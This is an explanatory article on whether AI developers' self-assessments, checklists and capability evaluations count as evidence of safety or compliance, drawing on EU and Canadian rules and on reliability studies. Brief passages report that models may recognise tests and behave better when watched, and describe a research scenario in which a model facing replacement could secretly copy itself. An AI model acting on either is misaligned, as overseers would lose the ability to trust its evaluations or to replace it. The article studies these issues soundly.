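# Whether AI developers' self-assessments count as evidence of safety or compliance

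## What a developer self-assessment is and how it produces a result

In a self-assessment, the organisation that built an AI system judges the system or the work done on it. The organisation usually answers set questions, which may come from a ministry, an industry association or a customer's purchasing office. Depending on the form, the answers either stay as text or go into a formula that produces a score, a level or a verdict such as "not high-risk". Regulators, customers and the public then rely on the result, often without seeing what it is based on.

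Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a customer asks on a form whether the company tested the software for bias. The company ticks "yes". That tick is an attestation, a statement with no evidence attached. The company could also hand over the test data, the selection rates for men and women, and a dated log of the test run. These are supporting artefacts, which an outsider can inspect. Artefacts can be thin or misleading too, but an outsider who has them has some chance of noticing.

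An assessment is first-party when the developer conducts it and third-party when an outside body with no part in building the system does. These labels identify the assessor, but they don't indicate how good the assessment is. An in-house team may know the system far better than any outsider could, and an outside auditor may spend only a few hours on it.

### The forms in use

The least demanding kind of self-assessment is a checklist for reflection. The best-known one is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2020. A team answers questions under seven headings, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and fairness. Using it is voluntary, there is no pass mark, and nobody outside the team has to see the answers.

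Maturity questionnaires assess the organisation more than the system. A maturity model sets out stages of progress so that a company can see how far along it is. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model turns the guide's recommendations into 60 statements under nine topics. Each statement describes a practice that a company could document, such as regularly evaluating its systems for security problems. An evaluator scores the statements and can record evidence in a column beside them. For a quicker result, a company can score only the nine topics.

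Dotan and colleagues deliberately excluded statements such as "our AI systems are fair", which claim a virtue rather than describe an action. They had reason to prefer actions. In earlier research that they cite, 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy in 2022, while 9% reported documenting their data and models and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Outsiders can also check actions more easily than virtues. But a high score describes how diligently a company works, so someone still has to show how that diligence affects the behavior of its systems.

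The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is a draft intended first for self-review and then as a basis for independent review. A "Reporter" collects material from the people who worked on the system, writes a short explanation for each criterion and cites the supporting document. A "Reviewer" then reads the material and marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. Under the checklist, organisations should "ideally" pursue outside review, but the Reviewer may be an executive of the same organisation. A checklist completed by both a Reporter and a Reviewer can therefore still be an entirely first-party assessment.

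The highest-stakes self-assessments come from the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out stronger safeguards for models that have them. Before releasing a model, the company runs capability evaluations (tests in which the model performs tasks and the company scores its behaviour) and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The test results inform this decision but don't settle it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards and said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

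### From answers to a level: Canada's form

Canada's scored form is the clearest example of how answers become a result, because its scoring rules are public. Federal departments must complete it for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The May 2026 version of the form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk. The department answers the questions about its own project, even if a supplier wrote the software.

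A fictional department wants software to score applications for a farm-relief grant and recommend which ones to approve. Its team answers questions in six areas of risk, where answers that indicate more risk score more points, up to a maximum for each area. The team then answers questions about mitigation, such as whom it consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail, and whether farmers can challenge a refusal. The team's scores below are fictional, but the maximum scores are real.

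| Area | Fictional score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **92** | **169** |
| Consultations | 8 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 54 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **62** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the raw impact score drops by 15%; otherwise it stays the same. The maximum mitigation score is 77, so the threshold is 61.6, and the team's 62 just meets it. Fifteen per cent of the raw impact score of 92 is 13.8, which leaves a current score of 78.2. That is 46% of the 169 possible points, within the 26% to 50% range for Level II, "moderate impact".

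If the team had one fewer mitigation point, 61, it would lose the whole deduction. Its current score would go back to 92 out of 169, or 54%, which would put the project at Level III, "high impact". The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in the decisions. For any project with a raw score between roughly 87 and 99, the answers about mitigation determine whether it falls in Level II or Level III.

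A team that does not know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team earns no credit for a safeguard it cannot vouch for, but on risk questions it makes the project look safer. If the fictional team had been unable to answer data questions that would have added eight points, its raw score would have been 84, just under 50%, and the project would have reached Level II with no mitigation credit.

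A system rated at a low impact level faces fewer requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps staff manage benefit claims give a raw score of 30 on an older version of the form. That score put the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor public notice.

A department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final version on a government website. Where applicable, it must also be ready to provide documentary evidence on request. Readers of the website therefore see mostly the department's own statements, while any supporting documents stay in its files.

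### Self-assessment in European law

In the European Union, self-assessment is the standard legal route to market for many AI systems. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside assessment under other EU law, such as certain medical devices. The rest serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

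The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from older EU product law: to assess conformity is to demonstrate whether a product, process or system fulfils specified requirements. The definition does not specify who must demonstrate this, but *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, does. For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, the provider must use internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body, the EU's term for an officially designated outside assessor. For the eighth, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant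 official standards or specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.

Internal control has three steps, according to *Annex VI* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. Annex VI contains no score and no set test that the system has to pass. After completing these checks, the provider signs a declaration of conformity.

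The legislators explained their decision in *Recital 125*. They considered outside assessment important for high-risk AI in general, given the systems' complexity and risks. But existing professional certifiers had experience in product safety, and AI posed different kinds of risk, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Their reason was a shortage of suitable assessors, not a finding that providers judge their own systems accurately. Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies later for the other seven headings, taking into account how well internal control has prevented harm and whether enough capable assessors exist.

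A provider can also decide that its own system is not high-risk. Under *Article 6*, in the Commission's edition, a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider documents its assessment before the system goes on sale, registers the system in an EU database and shows the documentation to national authorities if they ask. For a company whose product sorts CVs, this is probably the most important self-assessment, since a finding of "not high-risk" removes the need for a conformity assessment. The Commission was due to issue guidelines on these assessments by 2 February 2026 and published a draft in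 May.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the so-called digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main change is a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems with Annex III purposes were due to start in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

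The omnibus left internal control in place for the seven headings. For regulated products, it confirmed that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself on the basis of official standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's requirements. Providers who classify their own systems as "not high-risk" must still document and register them, but the omnibus removed two items from the database entry, including the provider's short summary of its grounds for the classification. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but the public will no longer see the summary that the 2024 text required.

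As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require any provider to carry out internal control, and it has produced no record of how well the procedure works. Evidence of that has to come from other forms of self-assessment and from other fields.

### Three uses of one form, and two claims

A team may fill in a self-assessment form to prompt its own thinking, while an organisation may use the same form to record who is responsible, and a developer may use it to prove something to an outsider.

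There is some evidence that filling in forms makes people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students play the roles of a product team and fill in one of three forms (Canada's, Microsoft's or one from the US government's council of chief information officers) for an imaginary video chatbot. Afterwards, half the students named a different value as the most urgent for the product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, where 5 meant "very concerned". Microsoft's form has a prompt about stereotyping. Five students who used it newly listed stereotyping among their top worries, and no student with another form did.

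This was a single 80-minute class in which every student completed a form, so the study cannot separate the effect of the forms from the effect of an hour's discussion. The stereotyping result is better evidence that the forms mattered, because it varied by form. None of these results depends on the students' answers being right, and a wrong answer that the team argues about may do more good than a correct one that nobody discusses.

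Recording responsibility asks a little more of the answers. The first questions on Canada's form, in the text that the Government of Canada circulates, are about the respondent's name and job title and the senior official in charge of the programme. The health coalition's checklist has spaces for initials and dates. If the system later harms someone, investigators know whom to question, and a false answer with a name beside it may help them more than a blank. (Under the amended AI Act a provider can also face a fine for misleading the EU's AI Office in reply to a request.)

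Using a self-assessment as proof is more demanding than using it as a prompt or a record, because an outsider who did not see the work wants to know whether the answers are true. A form can help a team think and give an investigator a useful record, yet still give a customer little reason to believe what it contains. The question of whether a self-assessment counts as evidence concerns only its use as proof. The argument that self-assessment makes engineers more thoughtful may be sound, but it does not answer that question.

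An outsider may also want proof that a system complies with a rule or proof that it is safe, and these are different claims. Compliance means meeting a list of requirements, so a system can fail because a document is missing even if it harms nobody. Safety depends on what happens when people use the system, including harms that no requirement covers. The worked example in the Coalition for Health AI's checklist shows how a team can meet a requirement while some patients are still worse off. One criterion is whether the team will systematically compare clinical outcomes across social groups. The fictional Reporter has made this comparison and found that Black patients return to the emergency room more often than others at the same risk threshold. Read literally, the criterion is met because the team compared the groups. The Reviewer notices the problem and marks the criterion as only partly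 met, but on a yes-or-no form it would have passed.

Self-assessment results that sound like verdicts on safety are often claims of neither safety nor compliance. Canada's Level I means that a system falls under the lightest set of duties, given the department's answers. Online questionnaires that sort systems under the AI Act mostly return a risk category and a list of the obligations that the law would place on the system described. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of these questionnaires. The developer of a frontier model can make both claims in one announcement. If it says that the model is below its threshold for biological weapons, it is making a safety claim about a single danger. If it adds that it followed its own framework, it is claiming compliance with a rule that it wrote and can amend.

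## The conditions a capability evaluation has to meet

A developer that says its model is too weak to help with biological weapons can usually cite capability evaluations. Those results deserve trust if they are reliable (a second attempt would produce the same results), have construct validity (they reflect the danger in question), and are independent (whoever produced them was free to report bad news). Psychologists developed much of the theory for tests of people, decades before anyone tested a language model.

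### Where the conditions come from

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated or when made by another competent assessor. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, linked the traditional concerns about reliability to the choice of tasks, the occasion and the scorer. A pupil's essay mark may depend on the question, the day and the teacher who marks it. A language model's score can shift for the same reasons, because the model may answer differently on a second run, do better on other problems or face a stricter grader.

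Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality that people take it to measure. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before they release a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two of the committee's members, explained the idea. Some tests have an obvious outside check. For example, an employer who picks workers by how well they handle blocks can later compare the scores with the workers' output. A test of anxiety has no such check, so the psychologist has to derive predictions from a theory of anxiety and see whether they hold.

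In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students who score high on a test tend to have sweatier palms after hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If ambition explained the result, a threat to the students' money should produce a different pattern, which a researcher can test. Cronbach and Meehl required anyone claiming construct validity to show "explicit, public steps of inference", and they objected to the rationalisations that test publishers offered instead.

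Safety, like anxiety, can't be established by a single measure. A company can count a system's refusals or accidents, but it also needs to argue why those counts show that the system is safe.

Messick stressed that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, or because the score also reflects something else, such as reading skill in a maths test. Irrelevant factors can also raise a score, as when a candidate in a reading test already knows the passage. Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none".

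A measurement can be reliable and still invalid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a program that grades answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It will accept the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

An assessor is independent if it is free from the developer's interests and money, and from the developer's control over access, method and publication. Testing theory offers less guidance on this condition, perhaps because people rarely score their own psychological tests. Cronbach and Meehl did set a related requirement, that an investigator who checks a test against an outcome must have an independent measure of that outcome. In AI, the company that built the system often chooses the test, runs it, scores it and decides what to publish, so independence has to be a separate condition.

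### What researchers ask of AI evaluations

AI researchers have borrowed this theory to fix a habit of their own field. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguished four levels: the loose concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the measurements the instrument produces. They argued that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Researchers can then label a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) "fairness" although nobody has settled which kind of fairness it measures.

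*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that an evaluation is meant to support. The further that claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is strong evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. An imperfect test can therefore still be useful if people draw a narrow enough conclusion from it.

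Their framework treats construct validity as one of five forms of validity, whereas Messick treated all of them as aspects of construct validity. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the questions are much the same. The right-hand column below applies those questions to a developer's claim that its software for ranking job applicants is unbiased.

| Form of validity | Question | For the hiring software |
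|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the evaluation cover all the relevant cases? | Did the test cover disabled applicants, or only men and women? |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with an established measure or predict a later outcome? | Do the selection rates in the test match those in real hiring rounds? |
| Construct | Does the evaluation capture the intended quality and only that? | Could unfair rankings hide behind equal selection rates? |
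| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does a test on office jobs tell a warehouse anything? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Will the developer tune the software to this one test? |

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) draw more practical advice from a review of 445 language model benchmarks. Benchmark creators should define the quality they want to measure, measure as little else as possible and choose representative tasks. They should disclose any reuse of older datasets and guard against models having seen the answers. They should also report statistical uncertainty, study models' errors and argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

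Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, sets minimum levels of agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. He asks for at least 0.67 in exploratory work, 0.70 when raters score safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 when the scores decide deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting. The lowest figure comes from Krippendorff's own guidance. Caban proposed the other two for these uses, so they are conventions, and a regulator could reasonably choose different values. If raters can't reach the threshold, he advises against lowering it, because the quality they are rating is probably defined too vaguely.

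Caban also argues that errors compound. Suppose an evaluation of an AI agent loses 30% of its validity because the tasks are unrepresentative, 20% because simulated users behave unlike real ones, and 25% in the grading. It keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of its validity. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the three losses are independent.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, which use "evaluation" to mean anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk.

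### How capability evaluations fall short

Few published evaluations meet all these conditions. In Bean and colleagues' review, 29 experts found a weakness in nearly every benchmark. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

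Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share in the whole field may be lower. He also cites a benchmark where an agent that did nothing passed the airline-booking tasks 38% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified shows how even a careful evaluation can lose its value. The benchmark gives a model a description of a fault in real open-source software, and automated tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500. Developers soon quoted their scores at almost every major release.

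OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Its reviewers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function named exactly "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems among the benchmark's 500, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

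However, some of the answers were in the models' training data. The problems come from public code repositories, which many developers also train models on. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not explicitly specify.

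A model with prior exposure to the tasks is like Messick's candidate who already knows the passage. The faulty tests lowered scores and the prior exposure raised them, and neither has much to do with skill at fixing software. The two errors may not cancel out, because exposure may differ from model to model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the general point that applying the same procedure to two systems is not enough to make their results comparable.

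OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Even without faulty tests or leaked answers, the original benchmark would have covered only a small part of programming. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, estimates that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the fixes in under an hour. The scores also depended on who ran the test and how. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch uses 484. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the tools and limits it gives models, and the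 same models scored significantly higher.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in psychology, in studies where people took the same test under instructions either to "tell the truth" or to "make yourself look good to an employer". If scores differ widely between the two, they reveal little about how people typically behave. A model that can tell a test from real use might likewise behave better when tested, and an evaluator who sees only its test behaviour can't measure the difference. This weakens safety claims most, because they concern what the model does when nobody is checking.

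Capability evaluations often lack independence too. OpenAI reports results on external and internal benchmarks with each model release and uses evaluations in its deployment and safety decisions. Its two audits show that a developer can openly criticize a test it relies on, but outsiders cannot tell how many flaws a developer finds but does not disclose.

A developer's position also affects where it looks for flaws in a benchmark. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model tended to fail, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient are mostly found on problems the model passes. The second audit screened the whole benchmark. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

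### What a system does and what a person says about it

Despite these faults, a capability evaluation has an advantage over a checklist because it records what a system did, and anyone with the tasks, the settings and access to the model can run it again. Auditors found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified through this kind of checking. They read the tests, compared them with the problem descriptions and probed the models for memorised answers.

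A tick beside "we tested for bias" on a self-assessment form records what a person said about the system. Filling in the form again produces another statement, perhaps from the same person. The customer sees only the tick, but its connection to the software's behaviour depends on someone having run a test, noticed the result and passed it on, and on how the person filling in the form understood the question and decided to answer it.

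If a company publishes a benchmark score without the tasks, settings or logs, readers have to take its word for what happened, so the score is an attestation. Running a model also can't show some things, such as whether a government department consulted the farmers whose applications its software would rank, and for these, meeting minutes are better evidence than any benchmark.

In a parallel case, AI researchers often describe a situation to a language model, ask what it would do and treat its answers as a measure of its safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this method lacks construct validity when used to predict the behaviour of agents, which are models inside software that lets them use tools and take actions.

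In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent at work in that company would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email that mentions the new version in passing. It would have to notice for itself what was at stake, and it could respond in many ways, with real effects, instead of choosing between two options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the questionnaire answer is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

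A developer's self-assessment form can lead readers to a similar unsupported inference. A company might answer "yes" when asked whether a human reviews each decision because its manual requires it, but a clerk with three hundred applications to clear before lunch may approve whatever the software recommends.

The parallel is limited because a company can consult its records before it answers, while a model may have no comparable way to find out how it would act. A conscientious company should therefore assess itself more accurately than a model does. But a company also has a product to sell, which gives it an incentive to assess itself favorably.

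### Whether a management tool needs to meet this standard

The designer of a self-assessment form could object that the form exists to help a team improve, so it doesn't need construct validity. Even Bean and colleagues, who hold benchmarks to a demanding standard, offer benchmark designers a checklist to fill in themselves. Strict measurement rules would make such tools slower and more expensive to use, and a team that had to prove every answer might stop admitting to gaps.

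The objection is right about forms that stay inside the team, and validity theory supports it. Shepard (2016) holds that validation research should evaluate a test for particular uses. A team that uses a checklist to plan its work therefore needs to show only that the checklist improves the planning.

A self-assessment form has to meet the principles of validity once an outsider relies on its answers as proof, even if the developer calls it a management tool. Messick applied these principles to questionnaires and ratings as well as tests, and to attributes of institutions as well as people. A team might fill in a form candidly to plan its work, and the sales department might later attach the same form to a bid. If the team knows this will happen, its instructions have in effect moved from "tell the truth" towards "make yourself look good to an employer".

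How much support the answers need depends on what the outsider concludes from them. A customer who infers only that the company has thought about bias needs little beyond the form. A customer who infers that the software treats applicants fairly needs far more under Salaudeen and colleagues' rule about the gap between measurement and claim, starting with the results of the bias test. A regulator who uses a scored form to decide which legal duties apply is using it for the kind of purpose for which Caban wants an agreement of 0.80, although he proposed that figure for evaluations of AI agents, not for paperwork.

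## Reliability: whether different assessors give the same answers

Suppose the company that sells the hiring software has an engineer and a compliance officer separately fill in the same self-assessment form. If their answers put the software in different risk classes, a customer who sees only one of the forms sees a result that depends on who filled it in as well as on the software.

Agreement between assessors is the most important kind of reliability for a form, but the same person should also give the same answers again if the system hasn't changed. Canadian departments complete their form twice. A different score the second time should reflect a change in the project, but it might only reflect a change in the assessor. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), a study of a common severity score for software vulnerabilities, mentions an expert who rescored a vulnerability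 without any new information and got a different result.

Consistency among items means that answers to related questions agree. If a company writes that it keeps an audit trail and later that it can't reconstruct past decisions, at least one answer is probably wrong. High consistency isn't always a good sign, though, because ticking "yes" to every question also produces it. Consistency can also be low when every answer is correct, since a company may keep excellent data records but have nobody supervising the software.

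### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. But two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has looked at the system. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor says "yes" and "no". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. Suppose the engineer and the compliance officer answer 100 items as follows.

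| | Officer: yes | Officer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer: yes** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Engineer: no** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 84 items, so pₒ is 0.84. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" on 77.44% of the items (0.88 × 0.88) and "no" on 1.44% (0.12 × 0.12). The sum, pₑ, is 0.7888, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.24.

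Kappa is low because both assessors say "yes" to nearly everything, so chance alone would produce most of their agreement. The customer cares most about the "no" answers, and the assessors rarely agreed on those. The engineer reported a problem on 12 items, and the officer reported one on only 4 of those 12. If both had instead said "yes" to 42 items and "no" to 42, and disagreed on the other 16, with each saying "yes" to 8, raw agreement would still be 0.84 but kappa would be 0.68.

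Kappa can be unfair to careful assessors. When a system is very good, they have few reasons to say "no", so a handful of disagreements will lower kappa sharply. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore also publish the raw counts.

On a scale from 0 to 3, a disagreement between 1 and 2 matters less than one between 0 and 3, so weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both be used with more than two assessors. Caban's thresholds apply to Krippendorff's alpha.

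For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. When several assessors score twenty systems, the scores vary because the systems differ, some assessors are stricter than others, and individual assessors are inconsistent. The ICC is the share of this variation that comes from real differences between the systems. If it is near 0, a score depends mostly on who gave it and when. Like kappa, the ICC falls when the systems are all much alike, because there is little real difference to detect.

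### What happened when people judged the same thing

There appears to be no published study in which several development teams independently complete the same impact assessment for the same AI system. The closest direct test is *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), in which 16 people, 7 with a legal background and 9 with a technical one, sorted eight AI systems into the four risk classes of the draft AI Act. Four systems were obvious cases, such as a spam filter, and four came from the literature on difficult cases, such as a robot that helps treat children with autism. Each participant classified half the systems unaided and half with a decision tree of up to 12 questions. Participants had received the relevant parts of the draft beforehand, according to the longer account in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024).

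Without the tree, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 on the obvious cases and 0.23 on the difficult ones. Participants put even the obvious cases in the right class only 65.6% of the time. This is worrying because the law lets providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk. But the participants had only a short description of each system, whereas a provider knows its product, and the legislators later changed the text. The figures are also imprecise because only eight people judged each system without the tree.

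Legal experts agreed more in a task that resembles the documentation check in the AI Act's internal control. For *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Six law students, law graduates and lawyers then scored the excerpts, three people to each, from 1 (very probably not compliant with a given article) to 5 (very probably compliant). Alpha was 0.651, just under the 0.67 that Caban accepts for exploratory work. It would have been 0.786 without two of the six, one consistently harsh and the other consistently generous. The widest disagreement concerned risk management for a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. Unlike these experts, a provider's staff could settle some doubts by asking the engineers.

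Assessors can also disagree when the form is more technical. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors used a fixed list of files to score 15 security controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. They gave identical scores on 60% of the 30 items and were within one level of each other on all but one. Kappa was 0.41 without weights and 0.58 with linear weights. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but no artefact showed it. On scanning for vulnerabilities in KServe, for example, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2. A developer's own staff could check whether such a control exists and would probably agree more often, but a study of two outsiders and two projects can't show by how much.

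The best agreement came from a simpler task, classifying legal requirements. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four raters sort 87 requirements of the AI Act by whether they address a risk specific to AI, demand a process or demand a document. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 overall, highest for documents (0.73) and lowest for AI risks (0.61), where raters needed the most judgement. The raters had first practised on 21 of the requirements, revising their instructions until they agreed well enough. Those 21 were included in the final 87, which probably inflated the agreement. The study shows that trained colleagues can classify legal text fairly consistently, but they did not have to decide whether any system met the requirements.

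Agreement was much lower when raters had to estimate harm. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee problems with AI applications. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI rated how strongly they agreed that each of the 989 resulting harms was likely and that it was severe, with three raters per harm. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The raters worked from short descriptions of hypothetical harms, and a developer would have more information. Still, many risk forms use these same two judgements, and some multiply them together.

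More expertise and fuller instructions may not solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers to messages about mental health. They had a written description for every point on the scales and spent 90 minutes practising together. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 is usually considered "poor". When the researchers pooled the factors, only about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention disorders.

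Carelessness doesn't explain most of this disagreement. On whether the model made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so scored 92% of the answers at 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the model didn't pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Both standards were defensible, and each psychiatrist applied theirs quite steadily. Many questions on developers' forms are easier, such as whether the company keeps an incident log, but "Is human oversight adequate?" is open to the same kind of dispute.

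The studies use different statistics and tasks, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Even so, people agreed more about what a text contains than about what it implies for safety.

Evidence on agreement over time comes from radiomics, where researchers extract measurements from medical scans, often to train predictive models, and use scored forms to judge the quality of studies. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, the ICC between raters who scored 33 papers was between 0.30 and 0.55. Other raters scored 17 of the papers twice, a month apart. The experienced ones matched their earlier totals almost perfectly, with ICCs of 0.91 to 0.99, while a less experienced one reached only 0.52. A company that always uses the same experienced assessor may therefore get very steady scores that another assessor would not reproduce.

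### Causes and remedies

Vague terms are one cause of disagreement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's risk criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the provider or deployer. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI systems with an online tool, then had another 67 use it alone. The participants worked on different systems, so the study couldn't measure agreement, but it did show where they got stuck. They had particular trouble with "safety component", a term that can decide whether a system is high-risk. The Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knows those rules can misclassify a system without noticing.

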